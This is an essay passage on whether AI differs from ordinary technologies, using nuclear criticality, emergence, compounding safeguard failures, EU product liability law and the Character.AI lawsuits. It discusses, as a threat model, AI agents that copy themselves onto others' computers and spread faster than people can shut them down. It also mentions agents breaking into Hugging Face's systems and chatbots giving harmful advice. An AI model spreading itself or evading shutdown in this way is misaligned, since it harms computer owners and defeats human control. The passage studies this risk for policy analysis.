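This comes to 10 when *k* = 0.9 and 100 when *k* = 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, the total grows without limit. After a thousand rounds, a million splits fall to about 43 if *k* is 0.99, but grow to about 21 billion if *k* is 1.01. The amount of uranium at which *k* reaches 1 is its *critical mass*.

In August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking bricks around a plutonium core at Los Alamos. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the core, which raised *k*. When he dropped the last brick onto the stack, the reaction surged, and he died of radiation poisoning 25 days later. The last brick was no different from the others. Adler would call the difference between the reaction before and after it fell superficial, because it depends on a threshold on an underlying scale. A difference that is superficial in this sense can still have serious consequences.

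The physicist Philip Anderson (1972) describes in *More Is Different* how larger collections of matter can behave in new ways without new laws. A molecule of ammonia is a pyramid, with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does this a tenth as often, on Anderson's figures. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does, so it keeps its left-handed or right-handed twist, even though the same laws govern all three molecules.

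Anderson accepts that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denies that someone who knew them could work out what large collections of particles will do. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, 30 years before they explained it. Likewise, we learn very little about what a large AI system can do from knowing that it only does arithmetic.

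He doubted, however, that the simple physical cases had a useful parallel in complex biological and cultural ones. He ended with an exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says the rich are different and Ernest Hemingway replies, "Yes, they have more money." A defender of AI could similarly reply to Vacura that neural networks are different in that they have more weights.

### What would show a threshold for AI

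Most increases do not cross a threshold. A pile of lead, for example, never goes critical, however large it gets. The defender can therefore fairly ask for evidence that AI is more like uranium, which does have such a threshold.

Enrico Fermi's team had such evidence in 1942, when they built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago from layers of graphite and uranium. They counted neutrons as the pile grew and predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. They could do this because they could safely measure the neutron count below the threshold and had a theory of what would happen above it.

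A sudden jump in a test score is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per digit, that rises to about 60 per cent, so a modest improvement in the underlying skill produces a large jump in the score. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the reported jumps in language models' abilities came from this kind of scoring.

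A more convincing threshold would involve a self-sustaining process, such as a chain reaction. One example would be an AI agent that can copy itself onto other people's computers. Its *R*, a number epidemiologists also use for infections, would be the average number of further copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If *R* were 0.9, the outbreak would die out, but if it were 1.1, the agent would spread until something changed. Researchers could estimate *R* in a sealed simulation while it was still well below 1, and check whether it rose with each new model.

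The AI Futures Project expects a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This loop might have a similar threshold, below which the gains peter out and above which they compound. METR's time horizons don't measure how close AI is to either threshold. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can break into other people's computers, but not that they could keep spreading faster than people could stop them.

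It is reasonable to demand proof from someone who claims that AI has already crossed a threshold, but less reasonable to require that proof when deciding what to risk. Someone stacking bricks around a plutonium core, for example, should not wait for proof that the next brick is dangerous before stopping.

### Differences that matter together

The precedents on the defender's list come from different machines. Thompson's circuit was opaque, but engineers could test nearly everything it was supposed to do. A personal computer is very general, but programmers can read most of its programs. A chatbot that only gives advice is opaque and general, but a person can check the advice before acting on it. An AI agent that is opaque, general and able to act without supervision makes inspection, testing and human checking harder all at once.

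Even if AI differs from other technologies only in degree, the effects of those differences can multiply. If inspection, testing and human checking each miss one fault in ten, independently of one another, one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If each instead misses half, one in eight gets through. Each safeguard then misses five times as many faults, but 125 times as many escape all three. These figures are invented, but they show how several modest differences, each with a precedent, could combine into a serious problem without one.

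AI systems are opaque and can do many kinds of work unsupervised. The nearest precedent for this combination is a human employee rather than another machine. Companies manage employees with references, contracts and the threat of dismissal, and it isn't obvious what would replace these for software.

A defender can reply that people often choose whether to combine these features. A bank that uses an opaque model can still limit it to one task or require a person to approve each payment. This reply works if companies are willing to give up some of the benefits they bought the agent for.

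### Ordinary artefacts, extraordinary dangers

Even if the defender is right that AI systems are ordinary artefacts, their dangers may not be ordinary. Nobody thinks a nuclear weapon is more than a technical artefact. It has no goals of its own, and physicists can explain how it works, but its dangers are not ordinary.

Engineered pathogens are living artefacts, but they don't have purposes of their own in any sense that worries philosophers. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a single gene to the mousepox virus while looking for a way to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and some that the researchers had vaccinated.

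Nuclear weapons release energy by a different physical process from earlier bombs, so the defender might object that they do differ in kind. But great destruction doesn't require a new process. In March 1945, American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with incendiary bombs, a toll comparable to that of the atomic bomb at Hiroshima.

A technology can also be a new kind of thing without being a grave danger. The phonograph was the first machine that could repeat a person's words in her own voice, and it was harmless. If Vacura is right that neural networks are a new kind of technology, then so are the networks that read cheques for banks, which are harmless too.

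A technology's danger depends on how much harm it can do, how quickly the harm spreads and whether anyone can stop it. A theory of artefacts can help with parts of this, for example by explaining why makers can't predict what a trained model will do, but we can't use it to estimate how much damage an unpredictable model could cause.

### Where the usual methods carry over

Defenders of the ordinary view can still argue, without any theory of what AI is, that people already know how to manage dangerous technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice largely takes this approach. Known methods help even with extreme dangers. For example, engineers fit nuclear weapons with coded locks, and armed forces require two people to act together to launch one.

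Many of these methods rely on learning from accidents. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight within three months of each other. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure inside until it split, and found that repeated use had weakened the metal. Their findings made later airliners safer. But this worked only because the airlines could ground the remaining Comets and each crash had a limited death toll.

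Most AI failures so far resemble the Comet's in this respect. When a chatbot invents a court decision, someone can find the mistake, and the company can correct the model. An agent whose *R* was above 1 would be different, because the first serious accident could continue while investigators were studying it. So whether ordinary safety methods are enough depends on what AI systems can do, and a defender can't establish that by calling AI an ordinary artefact.

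### AI as a product in European law

Legislators have to decide who pays for the harm AI causes, whether or not philosophers agree about what AI is. The main European law on this is the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that an injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

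The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its provider as the manufacturer, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in a data centre. This is not evidence that AI systems are technical artefacts, because the directive groups things by who should pay for the harm they cause, and it also counts electricity, gas and water as products.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is a test of safety rather than function, so a kettle that boils water well is still defective if it gives people electric shocks. A company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect or by writing an exclusion into its contract. A chatbot's terms of service would therefore give its maker little protection if its medical advice injured someone and a court found the product defective.

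The directive's preamble also states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Kroll would approve, because the company's ignorance would not excuse it. If an injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, for example because she would have to explain the inner workings of an opaque AI system, she need only show that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

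But a manufacturer is still not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because a company might argue that nobody could have known what its model had learned. Much will depend on the difference between discovering a defect and explaining it. No one could fully explain why Betley's fine-tuned model gave harmful advice, but anyone could have discovered that it did by telling it they were bored. The directive sets a demanding standard for the defence, the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, and lets countries remove the defence for particular types of product.

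Another difficulty is that the directive does not count information as a product. In 2021, the European Court of Justice applied the older rules to an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice injured her foot. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the physical paper. If a chatbot gives the same advice, a court will have to decide whether the software is defective or only delivered bad information.

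The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It leaves out discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are therefore liable without fault if an agent injures someone, but not for the money it loses. Only human beings can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have no such claim after an attack by someone else's agents.

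Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product goes on sale. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it, and some members of the European Parliament want to bring such rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The member compares AI to an ordinary product to argue for stricter rules, so the view that AI is an ordinary technology need not favour leaving AI companies alone.

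Some countries have already gone further. An Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, gives people harmed by AI special rules of evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but Parliament has not yet changed the law.

### The Character.AI cases

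American lawyers usually sort product claims into the three types listed in Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads*: manufacturing faults, design faults and failures to warn. Manufacturing faults are rare in AI models because a company can copy the weights exactly, so most complaints concern the design or the warnings.

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had become deeply attached to chatbots playing *Game of Thrones* characters. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service, not a product, and that its output was speech protected by the US Constitution. At that stage a judge takes the facts alleged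 in the complaint as true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

The judge allowed most of the case to go ahead in May 2025. American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, but they may treat whatever delivers them as a product. A Florida court had earlier ruled that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product in a suit that blamed it for distracting a driver. The judge in Garcia's case likewise held that Character.AI was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for those that arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages and giving the chatbots human mannerisms.

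The judge was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She drew on an earlier case in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the Supreme Court had asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company hands a decision to an AI tool. This resembles the question of whether developers design what their models learn to do. If nobody chose the chatbot's words, it is harder to defend them as somebody's expression.

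Most of the defects the judge singled out, such as a missing age check, belong to the AI system around the model. The ruling helps less when the harm comes from what the model learned. If a chatbot suggests that a bored user take expired drugs, one lawyer could call that a defect in the training and another an idea within the app.

No higher court has decided the matter in this case, because Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, as NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* reports. They also agreed to settle suits by other families. The legal scholar Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give false hope, though he also thought such suits might overwhelm the AI industry. Kentucky's attorney general is still suing Character.AI and calls its products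 defective.

In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026), it hopes to sell the business under court supervision and will close the app if no suitable buyer appears. People who win claims against a bankrupt company may get very little. The European directive allows countries to compensate victims from other funds in such cases.

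The same problem limits what product liability can do about very large accidents. A company has a strong reason to prevent harms it would have to pay for, but once it has lost everything it owns, a further billion euros of damage costs it nothing. Governments faced this problem with nuclear power and agreed treaties that, among other things, require operators to carry insurance. The directive therefore excludes nuclear accidents covered by those treaties, even though reactors are clearly artefacts.
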